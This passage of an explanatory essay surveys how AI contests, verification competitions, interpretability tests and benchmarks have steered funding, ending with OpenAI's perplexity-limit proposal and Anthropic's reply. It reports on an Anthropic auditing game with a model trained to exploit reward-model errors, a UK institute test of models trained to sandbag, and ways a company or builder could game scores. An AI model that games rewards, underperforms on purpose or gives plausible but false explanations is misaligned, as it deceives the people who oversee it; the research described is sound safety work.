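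The medallists fear that companies are now pursuing the proxy at the expense of the goal. They also fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work they depend on, which also raises questions of plagiarism. Students may lose the problems that teachers use to develop their skills. Ideas from AI "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to absorb them. But the medallists also say that AI could speed up real understanding, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control it.

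By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

### Gowers, Nguyen and other replies

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, agrees with much of the declaration and thinks mathematics is facing a crisis, but he does not accept that understanding is everyone's primary goal. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who want to understand, and value problems as a means to that. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its best public models, but says the company has never paid him.

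Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was less sympathetic. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, so a machine-checked theorem would be another tool. He adds that finding one's longitude used to take exceptional skill, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

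Nguyen's point about tools is strong, since a theorem is just as usable whoever proved it. The comparison with longitude is weaker, because a sailor needs only the ship's position, not the astronomy behind it, while many mathematicians want to know *why* a theorem is true. Nguyen also works for a company that competes in this race.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, points out that mathematicians set the benchmark themselves. They attached $1 million to each problem and never excluded computers. They also didn't lament when Grigori Perelman, working alone, solved the first of the prize problems in 2002. Gans is right about the prize, but the comparison with Perelman is weaker, because Perelman understood his proof and mathematicians had only that one to study. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's,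 makes a similar criticism of universities, which have long judged people by the number of papers they publish.

Some mathematicians want to change what earns credit. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes rewarding "motivated explanations" the way universities have rewarded new proofs. Frank Calegari argues in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) that his colleagues have more control over whom they hire and what they publish than over what trillion-dollar companies do. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Jeremy Avigad found the responses on mathematics blogs generally positive and encouraging.

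### Has verifiability won?

Companies use verifiable outputs to train models, and investors have paid for them. A proof in Lean is far better evidence than most of the demonstrations that funders have seen since the 1950s. A sceptic can run OpenAI's Lean file without the company's help, whereas reporters in 1954 could not test Dostert's translation program themselves.

The file establishes only that one theorem is true. It does not show how many other problems the 10,000 agents would have failed to solve, or how the same model will behave when asked to manage a computer network. A checked proof can also be hard to read. Calegari considers the October papers a watershed and finds tremendous ideas in them, but also calls them "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong. Lean could help catch the wrong ones.

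Developers favored checkable problems mainly because a program could mark millions of attempts at little cost, not because funders wanted systems they could trust. They would probably have trained on such problems even if no investor had cared about mathematics, although the publicity gave them a reason to aim at the most famous ones.

A more interpretable approach lost ground at the same time. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has tried to get computers to prove theorems by working out, as precisely as possible, how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, and he writes that one of the main motivations for its work has disappeared. Merit explains this better than funders' preferences do. Language models, helped by a great deal of computing power, proved more theorems, and no funder rejected the group's project for demonstrating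 poorly. Gowers still thinks it worth finding out how people prove theorems.

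## Contests that tested interpretability or verification itself

Lean checks individual answers, but a few funders since the 1980s have tested whether the systems themselves stay within a specification or whether people can understand them.

### The Orange Book

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted to plan occasional secret missions on a mainframe that people without security clearance also used, but government experts had just concluded that no existing computer could do this safely. After a decade of research, the Pentagon decided to grade the computers that companies already sold instead of paying contractors to build secure ones. It published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), by a security specialist who had reviewed the criteria before publication, describes this history.

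A centre at the National Security Agency evaluated the products. Grade C2 required ordinary protections, such as letting users decide who could read their files. The B grades added mandatory control, in which the system labels every file with its level of secrecy and stops any program from copying secret data into a file that an uncleared person can read. Grade A1 also required formal verification of the design, meaning a mathematical argument that it obeys the security policy. Drafts had included a higher grade that covered the program code too, but the final version mentioned this only as a future possibility.

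Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations, some of them of new versions of the same product:

| Grade | Name | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | 4 |

The Orange Book was written in the expectation that companies would start at C2 and work their way up as customers demanded more security, but few customers demanded it. Digital cancelled the evaluation of a high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a consulting company.

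Mandatory control was also awkward to use. Suppose an officer reading secret messages wants to send an unclassified reply. The system has no way to check whether the reply contains secrets, so it must block the message. In a Navy experiment with military email, a system of this kind proved almost unusable. Designers could add exceptions for trusted programs, but these undermined the mathematical model behind the guarantee.

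Companies also found the evaluations hard to predict. A draft had named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but it got only C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. Evaluators demanded extensive design documents even for the lower grades. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) says the criteria did not use the vocabulary of most manufacturers, managers and users. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* points out that they were also written for standalone computers, while offices were connecting theirs to networks.

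In 1987 the government settled for a lower grade. Its new policy, promoted as "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations rose to 17 in 1994. Buyers could therefore influence what companies submitted, but only up to the grade they required. In the late 1990s, security researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products turned out to be no harder to attack than others. Lipner concludes that the scheme did more harm than good. He later worked for Microsoft, so he may be more sympathetic to the companies than to the evaluators, but his figures support his claim that few products reached the top grade.

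### HACMS: hackers against a helicopter

DARPA later gave verified software a test that a military officer could follow without reading any proofs. It hired hackers to attack it.

In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, researchers wrote software together with proofs that a computer could check. They used an operating-system core called seL4, whose designers had proved that its code met its specification. They also had CompCert, which translates programs for a processor and provably preserves their meaning. *The HACMS program* credits faster processors, more automation and developing code and proofs together for making such proofs practical.

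In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Kathleen Fisher, who had led the programme, writes that researchers tried their methods on a hobby quadcopter and Boeing engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. At the start of the programme, a "red team" of professional hackers took complete control of both aircraft, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that theirs was safe.

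DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code and divided the software into partitions, so that breaking into one would not give access to the rest. They modified the helicopter in the same way. The red team, which could read the designs and source code, attacked the helicopter for six weeks without success. DARPA then let the team start inside the partition that ran the camera, but they could not get out of it. They failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots aboard. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes such a flight in February 2017, during which the safety pilot never touched the controls.

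The hackers' six weeks of failure are much better evidence than most demonstrations provide, because the hackers chose their own methods and the same kind of attack had succeeded before the changes. Their failure alone would not show that an attack was impossible, but the proofs covered every input to the verified parts, and the hackers were in effect testing whether the proofs' assumptions held on a real helicopter. The proofs did not show that the helicopter would always fly sensibly, and the method had not been applied to large neural networks.

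Some funding followed. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reports that the main aircraft project within HACMS was worth $18 million over four and a half years. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and says some companies and government agencies use them. But most commercial software still comes without proofs.

### A bound through one neuron

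To verify a neural network, researchers have to show that a property holds for every input in some range. They cannot test each input individually, so they calculate with whole ranges at once.

Consider a neuron with two inputs, *x* and *y*. It calculates 2*x* − 3*y* + 0.5 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Suppose *x* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *y* anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The result is lowest when *x* is small and *y* is large, and highest in the opposite case:

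- lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4
- highest: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4

The output is therefore always between 0.4 and 1.4. If the specification is that the output must never exceed 1.5, these two sums prove that the network meets it for infinitely many inputs.

The calculated ranges can become much too wide over several layers. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which is between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the ranges gets −1 to 1, because the ranges don't record that the two neurons' outputs are always equal. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes", though it says they work well in practice.

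One remedy is to split the range of *x* and bound each part separately. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5, and so does the upper half of the range. More splits make the bound tighter but leave more cases to check. A verifier can also split each neuron into the case where it outputs 0 and the case where it doesn't. A network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier needs bounds tight enough to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

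### The yearly verification competition

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) counted eleven in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

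Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property. A tool gets 10 points if it proves the property or finds an input that breaks it, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost.

The best results in 2026 show both how far the tools have come and where they struggle:

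| Networks | Proved | Broken | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Two image classifiers with 17 and 19 convolutional layers | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, with many hard questions | 27 | 11 | 60 |

Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 neurons. When researchers first checked the networks' properties, a single check could take days, and some never finished. Three tools later completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

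The image classifiers are much larger, including one with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified are narrow. A typical one is that the network will give a particular photo the same label if every pixel changes very slightly. One set of questions concerns a camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition also includes transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but their designers cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

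Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one in the main track, and another tool gave 94. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this with 912 test problems on the actual program code, but its networks have at most 170,000 parameters.

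The competition has not attracted much money. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026, and the organisers released their testing software partly because cloud bills had become a burden. Research grants came from the US Air Force, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Industry's interest is clearest where a regulator asks for evidence. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, because aviation authorities have to approve such software. Seven tools solved all 62 problems based on those networks.

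Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, was "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote its code from plain-language instructions. It came within 3% of the winner's score, so AI may make verification tools much cheaper to build.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wanted guarantees for far more capable systems. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. At first ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world to reduce the risks from other AI agents. It hoped for the sort of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. If the gatekeeper worked in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, ARIA hoped to persuade others that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

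ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the necessary machine learning, then cancelled the competition for the funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by the evaluation organisation METR showed the same. He thought commercial models would soon be able to do much of the work. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

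ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, which announced the change, says events had disproved its assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In that month's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

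ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It invites "blue teams" to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a central red team attacks the results. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it is too early to know whether these systems will withstand attack or whether anyone will adopt them.

The programme's old plan, new plan and stated reasons for changing direction are well documented. Benchmark results for ordinary AI models helped to redirect a programme whose purpose was to verify AI. HACMS also influenced the new plan, and both Dalrymple and Ammann cite it as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Personal connections may also have helped, since Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave his interview. The new work mostly uses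 AI to verify other software, which leaves open whether anyone can verify the AI itself.

### DARPA tests explanations on people

Verification can be useful even if nobody understands how a network works. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, focused on helping people understand AI systems. Its teams built systems that gave reasons for their output, for example by highlighting the part of a photo that had most affected a classification. In user studies, the teams compared people who saw only the AI's answers with people who also saw explanations.

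A 2021 retrospective by David Gunning, who started the programme, and three colleagues covered studies with about 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and could worsen it if they took too much effort to understand. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

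These results support the doctors who told MYCIN's developers that they wanted explanations, but also show that people can like an explanation without benefiting from it. The teams studied different tasks, so the programme did not produce a simple ranking of methods. DARPA collected the teams' software in a public toolkit, but no score for explanations became as standard as accuracy, so developers of large models could go on competing without one.

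### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company, held a public contest in explainable machine learning. Lenders need explanations because US law requires them to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Entrants used real data from FICO and had to combine accuracy with explainability. The judges scored each explanation on how useful it would be to a data scientist who knew the field but had not seen the model's prediction, and on how long it took to read.

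*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* describes a contest that asked for a complicated "black box" model and an explanation of it. A Duke University team led by Cynthia Rudin instead entered a model that was readable throughout. It grouped related facts about a borrower, scored each group, and combined the scores into an estimate of risk. Users could follow every step in an online tool. The team reported that its best black boxes were less than one percentage point more accurate than the readable model.

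IBM won, New York University came second, and Duke received a separate recognition award. Like Duke, IBM avoided a black box, using a method that produced short, readable rules. FICO nevertheless concluded that the winners had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". The Duke team concluded instead that people often use complex models when they don't need them.

The Duke team's conclusion is better supported for this kind of problem. If a readable model is about as accurate, a lender gains little from a black box with an explanation that may not match what the model does. But the contest used one table of credit data, in which each column already had a clear meaning. It is much harder to write a short, readable rule that recognises a cat from the pixels of an image. The awards publicised Rudin's argument, but there is little sign that they brought much new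 funding to readable models.

### Finding a planted flaw

Interpretability methods are easier to score when somebody already knows the right answer. In March 2025 Anthropic described a test in which one group of researchers trained a language model to have a hidden aim and other teams tried to discover it. The model had learned to exploit supposed errors in the reward models that score chatbots' responses. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, so the language model added chocolate even where it did not belong.

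Four teams had three days to investigate a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data all found the aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many smaller patterns that people can try to label. These teams also searched the training data, so their success does not show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

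The UK AI Security Institute reported a harder test in December 2025. A red team trained some models to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a blue team could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Examining the models' internals seemed more promising than reading only their answers, but it also produced errors. Training a model briefly on a correct example was the most dependable way to recover its hidden ability, though this sometimes improved honest models too, which could make them look like sandbaggers.

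These tests are fairer to interpretability than a contest on accuracy, because a team succeeds by discovering something true about the model. As in HACMS, one side tries to defeat the other. Their main weakness is that a flaw planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Anthropic and the institute both pay for research and could use the results to decide which methods to support, but neither offered the winners a large prize or contract.

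### Investors in interpretability

Private investors have nevertheless started to pay for interpretability. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that builds tools for examining and changing the inner workings of models, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. In February 2026 Goodfire announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, somewhat below the valuation of Harmonic, the proof-writing company.

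The first of these investments came a month after Anthropic published its hidden-aim test, which leaves little time for the test to have caused it. Anthropic already had a large interpretability team and its own reasons to support the field. Investors may also have expected companies to pay for tools that fix a model's mistakes, whether or not those tools made the model safer. The investments show that interpretability can now be sold, but not that contest results attracted the money.

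### Did these methods lose on merit?

The simplest explanation for the small role of verification and readable models is that they did not scale. A language model has billions of parameters, while the transformers in the verification competition have two or three layers. Ammann writes that the effort needed for proofs "has historically scaled poorly with system size". Networks can also lose accuracy when researchers train them to be verifiable. In tests reported by Ladner and colleagues, one such network classified 83.5% of small photos correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the answer for only 66%. Networks trained without this constraint get well over 90% on the same photos. A funder who wanted the most capable system therefore had good reason not to choose verifiable or readable models.

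This is largely convincing for language models, and their size is not the only difficulty. Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a specification of what to prove, and nobody knows how to write "give honest and harmless advice" in a form that a program could check.

The argument is weaker in other cases. On FICO's data, readable models performed about as well as black boxes, so scale gave lenders little reason to reject the readable ones. The Orange Book's top grade failed partly because high-assurance systems were expensive and awkward, but also because the government would not insist on them and other customers did not want them. HACMS succeeded on a real helicopter, yet most companies still sell software without proofs because they can usually find buyers anyway and fix the faults later.

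How well a method scales depends partly on how much people have invested in it, as the history of neural networks shows. With modest funding, the time needed to verify the collision-avoidance networks fell from days to under two minutes, and the verifiers now run on graphics processors, as the networks do. The tools' current limits are therefore partly a result of earlier funding decisions and cannot on their own justify those decisions. More money still might not have produced a verifier for language models, because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

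## Choosing evaluations in order to steer what gets built

Funders who held contests in verification or interpretability seldom used the results to decide who got large sums. A funder who wants systems that people can check could include a score for checkability when deciding who gets that money. The outcome would then depend heavily on how the funder combines that score with the others.

### How a scoring rule picks a winner

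Suppose two companies offer a government agency a system that decides benefit claims. The agency wants accuracy and auditability, meaning how well an outsider can find out why the system made a mistake. To measure auditability, the agency gives auditors ten wrong decisions whose causes a test team already knows, and counts how many causes the auditors find.

| System | Accuracy | Causes found | Auditability |
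|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 91% | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

On accuracy alone, A wins. Now suppose the agency gives auditability a weight *w*, a share of the total between 0 and 1:

total = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × auditability

B scores 0.7 higher than A on auditability and 0.03 lower on accuracy, so it wins if 0.7*w* is more than 0.03 × (1 − *w*), which is true when *w*, the weight on auditability, is above 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%. With a weight of 10%, A scores 0.866 and B scores 0.909.

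The weight auditability needs for B to win depends on how the agency scales accuracy. If every serious competitor scores above 90%, the agency might count 90% accuracy as 0 and 95% as 1. A's accuracy then becomes 0.8 and B's 0.2, and auditability needs a weight of about 46%, rather than 4%, before B wins. Someone who knows only the weights therefore can't tell how much the agency cares about either quality.

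The three-point difference in accuracy may also matter a lot. On 100,000 claims, A makes 6,000 mistakes and B makes 9,000. But if the agency tested each system on only 100 claims, A's lead is three claims and could easily be luck.

A minimum standard is simpler. If the agency requires an auditability score of at least 0.5, it excludes A no matter how accurate A is. It would also exclude a system with 99% accuracy and an auditability score of 0.49.

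### Raising the score without making the system easier to audit

Auditors' time is expensive, so the agency might replace the test with a cheaper measure, such as the share of decisions with a written reason. A's builders could then add a language model that writes a plausible reason for every decision. A's auditability score would rise from 0.2 to 1.0, and A would beat B on both measures. The auditors would still find only two causes in ten, because the added text doesn't describe how A reached its decision.

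Builders could also get around the original test. If the agency used the same ten mistakes every year, builders could make those ten easy to trace and leave everything else as it was. They could also submit a version made specially for the test, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The agency would do better to have an independent team prepare new mistakes each time, and to test the version it is going to use.

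*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) argues that a score measures performance on a particular set of data, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, which people should state and check. Even predicting how a system will do on new cases of the same kind requires that the test data had no part in building the system and that the test cases are a fair and large enough sample. The benefits agency must also assume that its prepared mistakes resemble the ones the system will make by accident. This assumption is the hardest to check, and it was also the main weakness of the tests in which researchers planted flaws in language models.

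### Weights, minimums, prizes, purchases and paying for the test

A weighted score rewards every improvement in auditability, but a large enough lead in accuracy can make up for having no auditability. A minimum standard prevents that, so it suits qualities that a funder would not trade for any gain elsewhere, but it gives builders no reason to exceed the minimum. Under the Orange Book, companies mostly stopped at the lower grades that customers asked for.

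Lawmakers use minimum standards too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help establish whether high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure enough, and to help identify the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. A test in a law affects every company that wants to sell in that market, so a badly chosen one does more damage there than in a contest.

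A prize lets competitors choose their methods, and the funder pays only if somebody succeeds. Prizes worked well for DARPA's desert races, where universities and sponsors covered most of the teams' costs. A prize would do less to change the plans of a company that expects to earn billions from its main model. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $2 million would win $200,000 on average, which is too little to train a large language model.

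Purchasing rules reach such companies more directly because they affect sales, and a buyer can apply them year after year. Digital applied such a rule when it required McDermott's program to configure 75% of orders correctly. According to earlier work cited in *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), standard tests matter a lot to public bodies because they have to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, while private firms may prefer something cheaper and less rigorous. A government is therefore well placed to require auditability in its contracts, though its influence depends on how much of the market it represents.

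Paying for a test can be the cheapest way to steer what gets built. Hardy and colleagues found that the mere existence of a benchmark can make a research subfield grow. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that DARPA had the authority and money to make common tasks the norm in AI, as it did with Charles Wayne's speech evaluations. But whoever pays for a test may also get to see it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, so a funder who wants a fair result should keep the questions from every developer being tested, even if that includes the funder.

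These methods work better together. The benefits agency could set a minimum of 0.5 for auditability and then buy the most accurate system that meets it. Builders would have to reach the minimum but would still compete on accuracy.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

A funder might pay for progress on a safety test and get a generally more capable model instead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this could happen. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

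They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined each model's scores into one number for its general capability. They used principal component analysis, which chooses the weight of each test so that the combined score captures as much as possible of the variation between models. One number captured about 71% of it. They then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests, using Spearman's rank correlation:

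correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%.

Two tests of whether people like a model's answers had high correlations, both with capability and with the amount of computing used in training:

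| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 80 conversations graded by language models | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench therefore behaved much like another capability test. Many laboratories count this kind of work as alignment and present it as safety research.

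The correlations may be much weaker among models of similar strength, because they were measured across a wide range, from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the best freely available models of the time. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. A safety gain can be real even when the test correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. A test with a low correlation may also still be a poor one.

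The finding still matters to grantmakers, because companies would have trained larger models anyway. One solution is to reward the part of a safety score that capability doesn't predict. Suppose the average model's safety score is 50 plus 5 for each point of capability. A model with a capability of 4 that scores 72 is 2 points above the expected 70, while a model with a capability of 0 that scores 60 is 10 points above the expected 50. The second model would therefore earn the larger reward despite its lower raw score.

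Ren and colleagues ask the makers of new safety tests to report how strongly the tests correlate with capability. Eriksson and colleagues later cited the study in a review as a reason to worry about the validity of safety tests, but they didn't repeat the measurements.

### How practitioners use scores

In September 2024 Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in universities, companies and policy. Almost all the earlier evidence about scores and money is about people who build systems or fund research. The interviewees also included people who choose a model for a product or advise on rules.

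The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to tell which of two models was better at a task, but whether they considered that enough to make a decision depended on their job. Academics generally considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of research progress. People who worked on products or policy often found them inadequate because the tests differed too much from what they wanted the model to do, and some developed private tests of their own. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment.

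These buyers often treated a benchmark as a minimum standard. If that is common, a funder who adds an auditability test may keep some opaque systems off the market, but should not expect a high score to sell a system by itself. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common it is, especially since the researchers found some participants through personal recommendations and social media. But the pattern is believable, because a company risks much more by deploying a model than by rejecting one.

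Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations set by their measured accuracy. They recommend that test designers consult experts in the field where people will use the system, say clearly what a score does and doesn't mean, and report trade-offs instead of a single number.

### Who sets the tests

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own names, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks. More than half were from 2023 or later. The researchers conclude that commercial and competitive pressures often put the top score ahead of wider social concerns, and that tests deserve as much scrutiny as the models. They found the publications by starting from well-known critical papers and following the references, so the review is a good catalogue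 of what can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, focus on power. Laboratories that top a leaderboard gain prestige, citations and trust, and as competing becomes more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to a few rich companies. Other researchers then design systems to do well on the same tests, so the tests help determine which kinds of systems people build. Koch and Peterson made a similar argument about accuracy scores, but Branford and Kraft add that this is unjust to smaller laboratories and to people the tests leave out, even if nobody intends harm.

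They cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which either used a disputed definition of the ability they were supposed to measure or didn't define it. A study Kraft co-wrote found that several of 20 question-answering tests had too many questions about men and Western places, and that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. A company that pays for progress on a test skewed this way is also paying for models to learn about the West, whether or not it means to.

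They go too far in saying that OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI over FrontierMath "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the December 2024 score, but Epoch's later, better-controlled test was informative. Their worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, since the companies with the most money can pay for the most attempts. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI.

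### OpenAI proposes a limit based on perplexity

Companies can also use a score to set a limit that they agree not to cross. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure and a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, when it has learned from a huge amount of writing but not yet from rewards.

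A model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, take the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

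The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested models on some of its own code, which it kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

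Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. An employee of METR, speaking personally, argued that a limit on computing power would not restrain a company that found a way to train a better model on the same machines, but that the improvement would show up in perplexity. The posts are quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of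 Intelligence* (2026), a blog commentary. OpenAI also put itself at some disadvantage by publishing its figures, since competitors can now see where it stands.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published his company's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

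It doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The figures below are from 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on the post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
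| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The blog commentary makes the same point with OpenAI's chart, which shows that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In those years, OpenAI's models improved mostly through training done after pretraining.

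Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas competitors in most of the contests since the 1980s wanted to look better than they were. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't.

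A model's loss and perplexity can easily change with how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 12 for each. One divides the passage into 12 tokens, so its loss is 1.0 and its perplexity is 2.7. The other uses 10 longer tokens, so its loss is 1.2 and its perplexity is 3.3. Companies' figures are hard to compare for this reason, and also because each company currently measures loss on its own code.

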